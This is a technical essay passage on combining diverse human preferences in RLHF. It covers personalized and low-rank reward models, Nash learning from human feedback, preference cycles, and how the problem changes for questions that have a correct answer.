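*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward can't align a model with both a majority and a minority if their preferences differ enough. One response is to give the reward model information about the rater. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each user and uses it to score answers.

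Low-rank reward modelling uses fewer resources by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. Each answer gets a few basis scores, and each person has a weight for each score. If an answer's basis scores are 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 1.4 for someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and −0.4 for someone with the weights reversed. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns the basis scores once from a large dataset, then adds new annotators to a "jury" by fitting only their weights.

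These methods usually need several labels from each identifiable person, not just anonymous pairs. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, each answer wins 50% of its comparisons with each rival. The same is true of a population in which every order is equally common, though the first population has two opposed camps and the second has none. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers. Rankings distinguish the two populations above because B is nobody's first choice in the first but is the first choice of a third of people in the second. OpenAI collected longer rankings for InstructGPT, but its loss splits them into pairs.

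Adapting answers to a group's preferences can do harm even when those preferences are known. A reward model fitted to users who share a misconception would reward answers that agree with it. Adapting the length or technical level of an explanation is much safer than adapting its facts.

### Comparing answers without scoring them

A pairwise preference model reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer, so it can represent a cycle. But if every answer loses to some other answer, which one should the policy give? Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a game between two policies, each trying to write the answer that people prefer. They look for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

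$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the two-thirds cycle, this policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. It wins half its comparisons against any opponent, whereas a policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons against one that always gave C.

During training, the policy writes one answer, a second policy writes another, and the preference model compares the two to produce the reward. Munos and colleagues got their best results when the second policy was a mixture of the current policy and the SFT model. On summaries, a language model judge preferred one such policy to an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed SFT model lost to the RLHF policy 85% of the time. The researchers say the experiment was not meant to show that their method is better, since the preference model and the reward model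 could differ in quality.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a short list of numbers, $v$, so the model doesn't have to read every pair of answers together. It computes the gap between two answers as $v_y^\top W v_{y'}$, where the matrix $W$ makes the sign reverse when the answers are swapped. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of the right size, every gap in the cycle is 0.69, which gives exactly the two-thirds preference. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separately models the part of people's preferences that fits a ranking and the part that cycles.

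Less is known about how often cycles occur among real answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can represent majority preferences if and only if there is no cycle. In their model of randomly generated rankings, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance that any answer beats all the others by majority falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers. But the model puts fixed limits on how much better one answer can be than another, and a correct answer among many wrong ones could easily break that assumption. A cycle among poor answers also wouldn't matter.

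*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges for cycles in their judgements of long answers to questions. The violation rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Each rate measures inconsistency within a single AI judge, so the figures don't show how often the majority preferences of humans form cycles.

Game-theoretic training doesn't solve the other problems. In the 51–49 example, it gives A every time, however strongly the minority feels, and it would still leave out the Pell Grant. Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty, it settles on a single answer whenever a majority prefers that answer to each alternative. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) therefore proposes policies that reflect groups in proportion to their size. However, by Gölz and colleagues' measure, game-theoretic training has the best possible worst case, and a KL limit doesn't worsen that result.

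### Whether one number is enough

One argument for the single score is that a system has to give some answer, so it needs some way to rank the options. Most alternatives also end in one number. ArmoRM adds up its objectives, a cautious developer picks a percentile, and a jury needs a voting rule.

Whitfill and Slocum's own mathematics supports this reply. They prove that a single score for each prompt and answer can exactly represent one developer's preferences between models, if those preferences are complete, consistent and obey two further standard conditions. Their objection is to inferring that score from comparisons.

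A population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking, and game-theoretic training shows that a policy can do without one by varying its answers. But the probabilities it assigns to A, B and C are still a compromise produced by someone's rule. The dispute is therefore mostly about where the trade-off is set and who can see it. When comparisons are pooled, the trade-off depends on which people and answers happened to be in the sample, whereas a developer who uses separate scores sets it openly. The developer may set it badly, but users or regulators can at least object to a particular weight.

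### Questions with a correct answer

When a question has a correct answer, raters supply evidence about a fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes this from other roles an annotator can have. Counting votes makes sense in this role, but adding raters helps only when the typical rater is better than chance. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If individual accuracy falls to 40%, as can happen with a popular misconception, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

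Correctness also removes most of the reason for cyclic preferences, and a developer who checks answers with a program doesn't need to combine preferences at all. The problem is therefore much smaller for mathematics with a known final answer than for advice. It is larger for explanations, where two accurate answers can differ in length, difficulty and coverage. Some questions also have several reasonable readings. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of an unclear request, and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant. Either approach can be right, but the judge's scores favored the first without making that choice explicit.

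Intensity matters even when every answer is either right or wrong, because errors on some questions are more serious than errors on others. If each correct answer earns a reward of 1, an error about a drug dose loses as much reward as an error about a film's release date. If the policy can't improve on both kinds of question, the balance between them depends on how many of each the developer put in the training set.
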